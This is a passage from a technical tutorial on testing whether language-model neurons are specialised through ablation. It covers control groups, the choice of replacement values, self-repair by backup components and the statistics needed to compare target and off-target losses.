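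Matching restricts which examples a researcher can use. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, compared words of different frequencies. Rare words tend to be longer and more often capitalised. To separate the effect of frequency from these differences, the researchers used only lower-case words and gave every frequency band the same mix of word lengths. This left 703 words in each of four bands. A fifth band, with the rarest words, had only 97 suitable ones, so they left it out of the main comparison.

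### When different examples lead to different parts

Searches on two subsets that use the same mechanism can return different parts of the model, even when the examples are well matched. Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that can perform a task almost as well as the whole model. The task was to copy, so after "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C" again, the model should predict "D". In each of five Pythia models, they ran three searches for each of the four frequency bands and three for a mixture of all four, which gave 75 circuits.

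In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had on average 36.6% of their combined connections in common, compared with 38.5% for two circuits from the same band. The difference was statistically significant, so frequency did affect which connections the search selected, but most of the variation would have appeared even between circuits from the same band.

They then tested whether the connections found for only one band improved accuracy on that band. They started with the connections common to all the circuits, added those specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on that band and on the others.

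| Model | Gain on the same band | Gain on other bands | Gain from random connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 12.2 points | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| Pythia-160M | 30.4 | 28.2 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-410M | 45.0 | 43.4 | 2.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 51.3 | 48.5 | 2.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.6 | 73.3 | 1.0 |

The "specific" connections helped every band almost equally. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this "phantom specialization" and attribute it to redundancy. When several routes through a model do the same job, a search keeps only some of them, and small differences between examples can affect which ones.

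The method can detect real specialisation. Small transformers were trained on a task with two rules, one requiring copying from the prompt and the other requiring recall of a memorised answer. In six of these models, separate ablations had confirmed that the rules used different components. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

Circuits of this kind treat each feed-forward block as a whole, so the frequency bands could still use different neurons inside the same block. But the lesson applies to neurons too. If separate searches on dates and on places return different neurons, the researcher should first repeat the search on new date questions to see how much two lists for the same function differ. The decisive test is still to remove each group of neurons and score the model on both subsets.

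### Random control groups

The stricter a control group is, the more alternative explanations it rules out.

| Control group | What it rules out | What could still explain the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random neurons from the whole model | Any group of this size would do the same damage | The neurons are in more fragile layers |
| Random neurons from the same layers | The layers explain the damage | The neurons are more active or have larger weights |
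| Neurons matched for activity or weight size | Any equally strong neurons would do the same damage | The model needs these neurons for everything |
| Neurons that do equal overall damage | A generally damaged model would lose as much on the target | The neurons serve some other feature of the target examples |

Using only a few random control groups makes it easy to mistake neurons the whole model needs for specialised ones, because the random groups will probably contain none of those neurons. LLaVA collapsed without five particular neurons. A random 1% of its neurons would include at least one of those five only about 5% of the time, and three such groups would all miss them 86% of the time. AlKhamissi and colleagues used three random groups per model, and Jamaa and colleagues used 15.

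The grammar study took its random neurons from the same layers as its 5,228 key neurons, with equal numbers in each layer. It then measured how often the predicted next word changed category.

| Category of the next word | Key neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Average | 41.2% | 3.6% |

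This control rules out the number of neurons and their layers as explanations. But the researchers picked the key neurons from those that contributed most to the model's predictions, and most random neurons contribute little. Many of the key neurons also seem to be important for several categories. In layer 20, the four categories' lists of top 100 neurons together contained only 209 different neurons.

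The study appears to have disabled the key neurons for all four categories together, so the figures could reflect general damage to the model. For instance, a badly damaged model might default to predicting nouns. Its predictions would then change category often after sentences that called for a verb, adjective or adverb, and less often after those that called for a noun. The table shows this pattern, although that doesn't prove the model defaulted to nouns.

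### Controls matched for strength

Setting a neuron to zero removes a contribution of size |a| × ‖v‖ from the residual stream, where a is the neuron's activation and ‖v‖ is the length of its output vector. Suppose the date neurons have an average activation of 2 on date questions, random neurons have an average activation of 0.1, and their output vectors are equally long. Removing the date neurons then takes away 20 times as much, so we would expect it to do more damage.

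A fairer control group would be neurons from the same layers that contribute as much as the date neurons on date questions but are as active on other text as on those questions. If removing them harms performance on date questions much less, strong activity alone can't explain the effect of removing the date neurons. The two groups have to be matched on date questions, because neurons with the same average activity over all text could be almost inactive on those questions.

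Weight size matters in the same way when researchers remove individual weights. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained six models further on novels in English, Chinese and French. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by how strongly the training loss responded to it. Then they zeroed the 1% of weights with the highest total score across the three languages, which they call the shared core. The score favours large weights, so zeroing a random 1% is not an equally strong intervention.

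### Controls matched for damage

Cui and colleagues tested whether the shared core contains what makes language models resemble the brain. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted the activity in brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%.

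It also left the model unable to predict text. In Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far worse than if the model had given every token in its vocabulary the same probability. Activity in a model this damaged would probably predict little about the brain, whichever weights were removed. Cui and colleagues included a random control and found that the losses were concentrated in the brain's language areas, but they acknowledge that neither fully resolves the problem. They call for lesions of varying size and for performance-matched controls, which remove different weights but damage language modelling by the same amount.

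A researcher can build such a control for neurons by removing random neurons until the model's loss on ordinary text has risen as much as it did when the chosen group was removed. If removing the date neurons lowers the date score by 30 points and removing the larger random group lowers it by 4, general damage is a poor explanation for the difference. The text used for matching should contain few dates. Otherwise, the damage to dates would count towards the general damage and make the control too severe.

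A damage-matched control group may need many times as many neurons as the target group, so it can't also match the target group's size. Reporting both kinds of control is better, because a random group of equal size shows whether the target neurons are unusually important, and a damage-matched group shows whether their importance is specific to the target.

Researchers can also compare groups found by the same method for different functions. Cui and colleagues also removed the 1% of weights that mattered more for one language than for the other two. In Mistral-8B, removing a language's own weights reduced how well the model predicted brain activity in native speakers of that language more than removing another language's weights did. These lesions left the models largely working, so this is better evidence of specialisation than the collapse after the core was removed. It would be stronger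 still if the three lesions did equal damage to the model overall.

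## How the neurons are removed, and how many

Removing the same neurons from the same model can lower its score on a set of tasks by 6 points or by 20, depending on what the researcher replaces their activations with. The drop also depends on how many neurons the researcher removes and how well the rest of the model compensates, either immediately or after more training.

### Four replacement values

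Replacing a neuron's activation a with another value r changes the signal that later layers receive by (r − a) × v, where v is the neuron's output vector. The common methods of removing neurons differ only in the value they use for r.

- In zero replacement, r is 0, so the neuron contributes nothing. This tests how the model performs without the neuron's output.
- In mean replacement, r is the neuron's average activation over many texts. This keeps the constant part of the neuron's contribution and tests whether the model needs the part that varies from text to text.
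- In resampled replacement, r is the neuron's activation on another text, chosen at random. The neuron really does take this value sometimes, so the test is whether it matters that the value belongs to the wrong text.
- In counterfactual replacement, r is the neuron's activation on a nearly identical prompt with a different right answer. This tests whether the neuron helps the model tell the two answers apart.

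Suppose a neuron pushes a model towards answering "true", and its activation is 3 on true statements and 1 on false ones. With equal numbers of each, its mean activation is 2. The table shows how each method changes the push towards "true".

| Replacement | New activation | Change on true statements | Change on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Mean | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| Resampled | 1 or 3 | −2 or 0 | 0 or +2 |
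| Counterfactual | 1 on true, 3 on false | −2 | +2 |

A weaker push towards "true" harms the model on true statements and helps it on false ones. Zero replacement would therefore make the neuron look useful only for true statements, although it helps to separate true statements from false ones. Mean replacement harms the model by 1 on both kinds, and resampling does the same on average. Counterfactual replacement harms it by 2 on both, because it reverses the neuron's signal instead of just removing it.

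Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all four methods on one scale. If a is the neuron's activation on the prompt, a′ its activation on the partner prompt and m the midpoint between them, the "dose" is

λ = 2(m − r) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner's value. For the invented neuron, setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −2 on true statements, which goes beyond the partner's value, and +2 on false ones, which exaggerates the original signal. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a researcher who uses zeros, means or resampled values doesn't choose the dose, which differs from one pair of prompts to the next.

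Mean replacement also requires choosing which texts to average over. Suppose the date neurons have an average activation of 2 on date questions and 0.1 on the other 90% of the test, so their overall mean is 0.29. Replacing their activations with 0.29 removes nearly everything they contribute to date questions. Replacing them with 2 keeps the signal that the question is about a date and removes only the differences between one date question and another. If the neurons' job is to recognise date questions, replacing their activations with 2 could easily fail to reveal it.

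### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage that ablating a component can cause. "Deletion" is the loss of information the component provided about the text. "Spoofing" happens when the replacement value makes later layers process the text as if it were a different text, or puts them in a state that no real text would produce.

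To reduce spoofing, "Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" replaces a component's output with the constant value that harms the model least. Any constant deletes all the information about the text, so if another constant or a resampled value does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing. The test used GPT-2 Small on sentences where the model has to give the right one of two names. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero replacement, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. By this measure, spoofing caused most of the damage from all three usual methods. The components were attention heads and entire feed-forward blocks, so the proportions may be different for small groups of neurons.

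If the researcher chooses the best constant to minimise damage over the whole test, it will mostly suit the off-target examples, because there are more of them. That could make neurons look more specialised than they are.

Resampling a neuron's activation often does more damage than replacing it with a constant, because resampling usually changes the activation more. If the activation has mean μ and variance σ², the expected squared change is σ² for mean replacement, μ² + σ² for zero replacement and 2σ² for resampling. Resampling therefore disturbs later layers more than mean replacement does, and more than zero replacement does unless |μ| is at least σ.

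In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) compared ways of replacing the activations of a random half of the units in Mistral-7B's attention blocks. Next-token accuracy fell from 60.1% to 49.7% with mean activations, to 48.0% with zeros, and to between 17.9% and 27.0% with three kinds of resampled activations. The resampled activations came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, so resampling from ordinary text might do less harm.

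### Three methods compared in Qwen2.5-32B

Han and colleagues used counterfactual values in their main experiment on 46 tasks, then repeated it with means and zeros in one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell below gives the points lost on other tasks in the neurons' own domain, then the points lost in other domains, with the ratio in brackets.

| Neurons removed | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
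| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 (49) | 6.2 / 0.6 (10) | 8.5 / 0.7 (12) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 (12) | 8.0 / 0.6 (13) | 6.2 / 0.7 (9) |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 (4) | 1.8 / 0.6 (3) | 3.7 / 0.6 (6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 (4) | 1.9 / 0.6 (3) | 1.5 / 0.6 (2.5) |

In all 12 cells, the neurons matter more for their own domain than for the others, but the size of the effect and the ranking of the domains vary with the replacement method. Formal reasoning suffers the largest loss under counterfactual and mean replacement, while language does under zero replacement. The ratio for language falls from 49 to 10 when means replace counterfactual values, partly because the loss in other domains rises from 0.4 to 0.6 points, a difference that hardly matters in itself.

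Han and colleagues say that losses are larger under counterfactual replacement because it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. How they chose the neurons probably contributes too. Their attribution score estimates the effect of this same replacement, so it favours neurons for which the effect is large.

The 19.6 points therefore do not measure how much of the model's language ability depends on these neurons, because a strong enough push in the wrong direction can change an answer even if other neurons still carry the right information. The 6.2 points under mean replacement are probably closer to what the model loses when the neurons' information is missing, although an average can also distort what later layers compute.

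Comparing the three removal methods slightly strengthens the evidence for specialised social neurons, which was weaker than the evidence for the other three domains in the main experiment. Under counterfactual replacement, removing social neurons did not harm social tasks significantly more than removing other domains' neurons did (p = 0.066). The difference was significant under the other two methods, but it was only 0.9 points with mean replacement and 0.7 points with zero replacement.

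### Selectivity as a curve over group size

Han and colleagues also varied the number of neurons removed from the same model, using counterfactual values. The losses below are averages over the four domains. The last column is the increase in loss in the neurons' own domain divided by the increase elsewhere, both measured from the row above.

| Neurons removed | Own domain | Other domains | Difference | Ratio | Ratio of extra losses |
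|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.16 | 13.8 | 12.9 | |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.04 | 16.3 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.20 | 22.8 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.64 | 26.4 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

The smallest group is the most selective when measured by the ratio, but the largest is when measured by the difference. Each larger group adds neurons that are less selective than those in the smaller one, so the ratio falls. But removing the added neurons still harms the model more in their own domain than elsewhere, so the difference grows. The difference can't grow forever, because removing every neuron would leave the model equally incapable in every domain.

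No single group size suits every function. Suppose one function relies on 200 neurons and another on 5,000, and a researcher removes 2,000 for each. The first group contains at least 1,800 neurons the function doesn't rely on, so it may look unselective. The second leaves out at least 3,000 of the relevant neurons, so removing it may do little damage.

For this reason, a paper should report selectivity as a curve of target and off-target losses at several group sizes. A reader can then compare two functions at sizes that cause the same target loss. The curve should also include results for random groups of each size. Without them, it isn't clear how much of the 16.64-point loss in other domains comes from removing these particular neurons and how much from removing any 5% of the model.

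The curve depends on how the researcher ranks the neurons. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image classifiers into 16 equal groups, according to how selective and how active they were. Removing the group that was both most selective and most active did the most damage to recognition of the target class. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed "bookcase" down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking of possible classes for pictures of bookcases. Removing groups that were equally selective but less active did much less damage, so ranking units by selectivity alone would mix units that matter a lot with units that matter much less.

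### Ablation with and without retraining

Scoring a model straight after ablation shows whether the trained model uses the neurons. Retraining the ablated model before scoring it shows whether the remaining neurons can learn to do the same job. Removing the neurons before any training tests whether the model needs them to learn the job.

*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) removed neurons associated with particular concepts from a model that labels names in text, then retrained it. Removing the same number of random neurons, as a control, did more damage. It lowered the F1 score to 0.219, and after two passes through the training data the score was only 0.330. With further training, the model slightly outperformed the original. Someone who scored it only after all the retraining could have concluded that it had never used the missing neurons.

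For the same reason, in Griffiths and Musolesi's semantic-role experiments, only the models they did not retrain after the ablation, such as GPT-2 Small, can show whether a model was using its role neurons.

Retraining can also make neurons look specialised when they are not, because small subsets have little influence on the average loss that training minimises. Suppose an ablation lowers the score by 20 points on every kind of question, and brief retraining repairs the common kinds first. The remaining damage will be mostly on rare kinds, and the neurons will look specialised for them. To detect this, researchers can remove random neurons from a control model and retrain it on the same data for the same time.

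The effect of removing neurons may also depend on when in training they are removed. *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition* (2026) studied a small simulated brain circuit, not a language model, with units modelled on a rare type of brain cell. All 13 networks trained without these units from the start succeeded. When the study removed the units after 5, 10 or 25 passes through the training data, 4 of 37 networks failed, and after 50 passes none of 12 did. The paper attributes this to the other units coming to depend on the special ones early in training. This is plausible, but if the runs were independent, all four failures would fall among those 37 networks by chance about one time in eight.

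### Redundancy and self-repair

A model can also make up for missing neurons without retraining. In the simplest case, several neurons do the same job. For example, six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B promote words starting with a vowel after "an". *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* suggests such redundancy as one reason ablations harmed some classes of handwritten digit much more than others. Its network lost the most accuracy on sevens and the least on threes, although the two classes were equally easy to separate in the original data.

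In self-repair, later parts of the model offset the damage from an ablation by changing their output. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. They measured the effect on the logit of the model's preferred next word, which is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. When they replaced a layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to that logit, and some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower it did so less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit.

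In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They compared each head's direct contribution to the right word's logit with the total change after its removal. If a head contributes 0.5 directly but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. The repair varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the direct contribution, so that removing the head raised the right word's logit.

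Rushing and Nanda traced perhaps 30% of the repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Replacing a component's output with zeros can change the stream's size especially strongly, and for one head it raised the logit of the correct word. They therefore suggest avoiding zeros or holding the normalisation fixed during the ablation.

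Much of the rest came from a few neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right word's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it does, namely this kind of opposition. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on paired true and false statements. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two neurons with those from the other statement in the pair cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 53% to 57%. They then changed these activations in steps and measured how much 81 later units contributed. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal is gone and then rise, but 68 of the units responded roughly in proportion to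 the change, and 52 of these opposed the original neurons.

Straight lines fitted to three of the steps predicted the two steps in between well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across models. That favours a constant opposition over a switch, though other smooth curves might fit too. The study covers only one task and only units whose output weights were linked to words about truth or falsity, so it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the repair in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. But the methods differ, and swapping in a partner's activation doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a head does.

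### How backups hide specialisation

Suppose a model has two groups of date neurons, A and B, and either group alone is enough to answer most date questions. Date questions make up 10% of the test.

| Neurons removed | Δ on dates | Δ on other questions | Δ overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| B | −2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| A and B | −40 | −1 | −4.9 |
| A and random neurons, as many as in B | −2 | −1 | −1.1 |

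Removing either group alone has little effect on the target score or the overall score. Removing both shows that the model needs at least one of them for dates. The interaction is the joint change minus the two separate changes, −40 + 1 + 2 = −37 points. The control in the last row is needed because removing more neurons tends to do more damage, whichever neurons they are.

Backups can also make a group of neurons look specialised when it isn't. If the group helps with every kind of question but the model has backups for everything except dates, removing the group will harm only answers about dates. The model does need these neurons only for dates, but calling them "date neurons" would misdescribe what they do. Removing the backups too would reveal the losses on other questions. Conversely, if the model has a backup only for dates, removing real date neurons may harm answers about dates no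 more than other answers.

### Removing the backups too

Trying every pair of groups is rarely practical, so Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, search for components that become more important after a known group is gone:

growth = effect of removing u after the known group − effect of removing u alone

They tested this on attention heads in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads normally supply the name, and earlier research had identified eight backup heads. Removing the three heads lowered the margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all 11 heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

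Ranking heads by growth separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best standard method that examines only the intact model scored 0.67. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage to the model, the ranking scored 0.40, so its success depended on which heads were removed and not just on the amount of damage.

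After removing the three main heads, they also blocked the repair directly by holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90. Holding eight random heads in the same way lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation. This is good evidence that the method found heads that carry out the repair. The method was less successful beyond this well-studied example. In 12 tests on four mechanisms, growth agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

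A researcher could use the same search on neurons, starting with the supposed date neurons and ranking the others by how much their effect on date questions grows once those are ablated. The ranking and the final score should use different questions, since otherwise the test of ablating them all together would be circular. The researcher should also score this joint ablation on off-target examples, because neurons that matter more in a damaged model may matter more for all kinds of questions.

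### Restoring the neurons alone

Ablation tests whether a model needs a group of neurons, and the reverse experiment tests whether the group is enough to restore the right answer. For example, a researcher takes a text in which a museum opened in 1994 and a copy with the year changed to 1987, then runs the model on the copy but replaces group A's activations with those from the original. If the answer changes from 1987 to 1994, group A carries enough information to determine the year, even if removing it did not worsen the model's answers because group B could replace it.

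The researcher would then repeat this with two texts that give different places. If the date neurons are specialised, restoring them should do little to bring back the right place.

Restoration has the opposite weakness to ablation, since it can miss groups that the model needs together. If a model needs group A to find the date in the text and group B to turn it into an answer, restoring either group alone may have no effect. Ablation detects such groups easily, because removing either one loses the answer.

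## A complete test worked with numbers

Suppose a researcher thinks that 40 neurons in a language model are specialised for dates. They picked the neurons using one set of questions and will score the ablation on 2,000 new questions, of which 160 (8%) ask for a date. The intact model answers 70% of both the date questions and the other questions correctly, so drops in accuracy are roughly comparable between the two groups.

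Before ablating anything, the researcher writes down which result would support the claim. If the neurons are specialised, removing them should harm answers about dates more than other answers, so the main result will be the difference between two changes:

D = Δ_target − Δ_off

The researcher also plans to compare D with the same difference for 99 control groups, and decides that an off-target loss of less than 2 points is small enough to ignore. Making these choices in advance prevents the researcher from picking whichever comparison or threshold favours the claim.

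The researcher then ablates the neurons. Of the 160 date questions, the model now misses 34 that it had answered correctly and correctly answers 6 that it had missed, so its accuracy falls from 70% to 52.5%. On the other 1,840 questions, it loses 60 correct answers and gains 42.

### Errors from flipped answers

Another 160 date questions would have given a slightly different result. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that someone could have asked. The standard error estimates how much the measured change would typically vary from one sample to another. An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change contains the true change for about 95% of samples.

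The intact and ablated models answer the same questions, so only the answers that flip between right and wrong affect the result. If L answers out of n are lost and G are gained, then

Δ = (G − L) / n

SE = √( ((L + G) / n − Δ²) / n )

| | Questions | Lost | Gained | Δ | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 160 | 34 | 6 | −17.5 | 3.7 | −17.5 ± 7.3 |
| Other questions | 1,840 | 60 | 42 | −1.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 ± 1.1 |
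| All questions | 2,000 | 94 | 48 | −2.3 | 0.6 | −2.3 ± 1.2 |

A reader who knew only the accuracies before and after ablation would have to treat them as results from two unrelated samples, which would give intervals of ±10.5 for dates and ±3.0 for the other questions. Pairing the answers makes the interval for the other questions almost three times narrower without more data, because the two models mostly get the same questions right and wrong.

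McNemar's test uses the same counts to ask whether a change could be due to chance. If the ablation had no systematic effect, a flipped answer would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. The test statistic is

z = (L − G) / √(L + G)

which is 4.4 for dates (p ≈ 0.00001) and 1.8 for the other questions (p = 0.07).

When few answers flip, the choice of McNemar test version matters. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no real effect. At the 5% level, the formula above gave false positives up to 5.4% of the time. The traditional exact test averaged only 2.0%, so it loses much of its power to detect real effects. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Its false positive rate never exceeded 5% in these scenarios.

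These calculations assume that the questions are independent, but questions about the same passage usually aren't. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small.

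Suppose the 160 date questions came from 40 passages, four from each, and the changes within a passage had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 3 × 0.3) = 1.38, and the interval for dates would widen from ±7.3 to ±10. The rest of this example assumes every question has its own passage.

### Testing the difference between the changes

The main result is D = −17.5 − (−1.0) = −16.5 points. The two subsets contain different questions, so their errors are independent and the squared standard errors add up:

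SE_D = √(3.7² + 0.5²) ≈ 3.7

The 95% interval is −16.5 ± 7.3, which is well below zero. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 160 date questions. If the date questions and the others shared passages, their errors would no longer be independent. The researcher could then repeatedly draw whole passages at random with replacement, recalculate D each time, and use the standard deviation of the results as the standard error.

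This step can't safely be replaced by noting that the ablation had a significant effect on dates (p ≈ 0.00001) but not on other questions (p = 0.07). That reasoning gives the right answer here, but it can easily fail. Here is another invented ablation, scored on 160 date questions and 160 place questions.

| | Lost | Gained | Δ | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 18 | 7 | −6.9 | 0.03 |
| Places | 14 | 8 | −3.8 | 0.20 |
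| Difference | | | −3.1 ± 8.3 | 0.46 |

The loss is significant for dates and not for places, but there is almost no evidence that the neurons matter more for dates. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) gives a more extreme example: two identical experiments can produce p = 0.2 and p = 0.005 when their results are only 1.1 standard errors apart.

Comparing p-values can reverse the conclusion when the subsets differ in size. Suppose that, after ablation, 20 of the model's answers to 160 date questions change from right to wrong and 12 change from wrong to right, a drop of 5 points. On the other 1,840 questions, 66 answers become wrong and 42 become right, a drop of 1.3 points. Only the smaller drop is significant (p = 0.02, against 0.16 for dates), because the test has so many more off-target questions. Judging by the p-values alone, someone would conclude that the neurons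 matter for the other questions but not for dates, although accuracy fell more on dates.

This mistake is very common in neuroscience. Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, found 157 papers in leading journals whose claims required a comparison between two effects. In 78 the researchers tested the difference, and in 79 they compared significance levels at least once. In one of the paper's invented examples, which resembles an ablation study, damage to one brain area significantly slows rats in a maze, damage to either of two neighbouring areas has no significant effect, and the researchers conclude that the first area has a specific role in spatial memory. To support that conclusion, they would have to show that damage to the first area slows rats more than damage to either of the others.

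The problem was still common fifteen years later. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 papers whose titles claimed that an effect differs between the sexes. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested males and females separately and compared the p-values. Only 48 papers contained appropriate evidence for the claim in the title. In another 18, the researchers had run the right test and reported that the result was not significant.

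Han and colleagues avoided this error in their study of 46 tasks by running their permutation test on the difference between the losses within and across domains.

### Ranking the neurons against control groups

The interval for D accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of neurons. Removing almost any 40 neurons from these layers might harm performance on date questions more than on other questions. The researcher therefore ablates 99 control groups, matched for layer and activity, and calculates D for each on the same 2,000 questions.

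If the date neurons were no different from the control groups, they would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The p-value is

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1)

where m is the number of control groups and b is the number with a D at least as negative as that of the date neurons. Suppose the most negative control group has a D of −3.9. Then b is 0 and p is 0.01, the lowest value that 99 control groups allow.

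Many researchers use b/m instead, which here would give a p-value of zero. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 20 control groups and a threshold of 0.05, the false positive rate is 2/21, or 9.5%. The error is worse when a researcher tests many groups. In an example from genetics, testing 30,000 genes with no real effect, using 1,000 random shuffles for each, would yield about 30 p-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple tests could remove.

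The formula also shows how little a few control groups can establish. By this test, the three random groups per model that AlKhamissi and colleagues used could not give a p-value below 0.25 for any one model, and the 15 that Jamaa and colleagues used could not give one below 0.06. (Both studies tested many models, which adds evidence that this calculation leaves out.)

The value of p depends only on the date neurons' rank among the control groups, so it would still be 0.01 if their D were −4. The researcher should therefore also report that the nearest control group had a D of −3.9, more than 12 points from the date neurons' actual D.

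### Showing that off-target harm is small

The off-target change was not significant, but a test with only 20 off-target questions would usually miss a drop of 10 points, so the ablation may still have harmed other abilities.

To show that the harm is small, the researcher needs an equivalence test, which starts from the assumption that the change is at least as large as a chosen margin and rejects this only if the data are precise enough. The researcher calculates a 90% interval (1.645 standard errors on each side) and checks whether it lies entirely within the margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for harm and one for improvement.

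The 90% interval runs from −1.9 to −0.1, inside the planned margin of ±2 points. The researcher can therefore conclude that removing the neurons changes off-target accuracy by less than 2 points. The interval is entirely below zero, however, so they can't claim the removal does no harm. The test would have failed with a margin of 1 point.

The margin has to be fixed in advance, as it was in the method that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adapted to compare language models. It also has to suit the purpose of the test. A margin of two percentage points on 1,840 questions is about 37 answers, more than the net 28 that the model lost on dates. An engineer planning to delete the neurons might well want a stricter margin than a researcher trying to learn what they do.

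Establishing equivalence takes many questions. If an ablation has no true average effect but flips 5.5% of answers, a researcher needs about 1,180 questions for an 80% chance of showing that the change is under 2 points. A subset of 160 is far too small, so a claim that an ablation left some rare ability intact usually has weak support.

### Looking inside the off-target average

The off-target score is an average, so it can hide losses on particular kinds of question. Suppose the 1,840 questions divide into 11 kinds, with about 167 of each. Including dates, the researcher has 12 results to test.

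| Kind of question | Lost | Gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 34 | 6 | 0.00001 |
| Clock times | 14 | 2 | 0.003 |
| Ages | 9 | 1 | 0.011 |
| Prices | 2 | 9 | 0.035 |
| Eight other kinds | 35 | 30 | all above 0.1 |

If the ablation had no effect on anything, 12 independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 46% of the time. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. It multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, the next by 10 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Dates pass easily, clock times pass with a product of 0.03, and ages fail with 0.11.

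The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it allows some false positives, aiming to keep them below 5% of the positive results on average. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/12 and counts every result up to the last one that passes as positive. The threshold for ages is 0.0125, so ages now count as harmed too. This method suits a search for side effects that the researcher will check on new questions, while Holm's is better for a claim in a paper's title.

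Whichever method they use, researchers should correct for every comparison they made, including those they don't report. In *evalci*, a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) applied this rule to a published table of nine language models. Ranking them involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were no longer significant, even though the test had 14,042 questions.

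In the invented test, accuracy on clock times fell by 7.2 points, so the "date neurons" probably do something that dates and clock times share. The difference between the drops on dates and clock times is −10.3 ± 8.6, so the neurons still appear to matter more for dates. The equivalence test is still correct about the off-target average, but that average alone doesn't reveal the drop on clock times.

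### Variation across seeds

So far, every result comes from one trained model. To claim anything about how models of this kind are generally organised, the researcher has to train several from different random seeds, find the date neurons in each, and repeat the ablation. Suppose five seeds give D values of −16.5, −9.8, −21.0, −12.4 and −4.9. The mean is −12.9 and the standard deviation is 6.2. Dividing the standard deviation by √5 gives a standard error of 2.8. With only five results, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96, so the interval is −12.9 ± 7.7.

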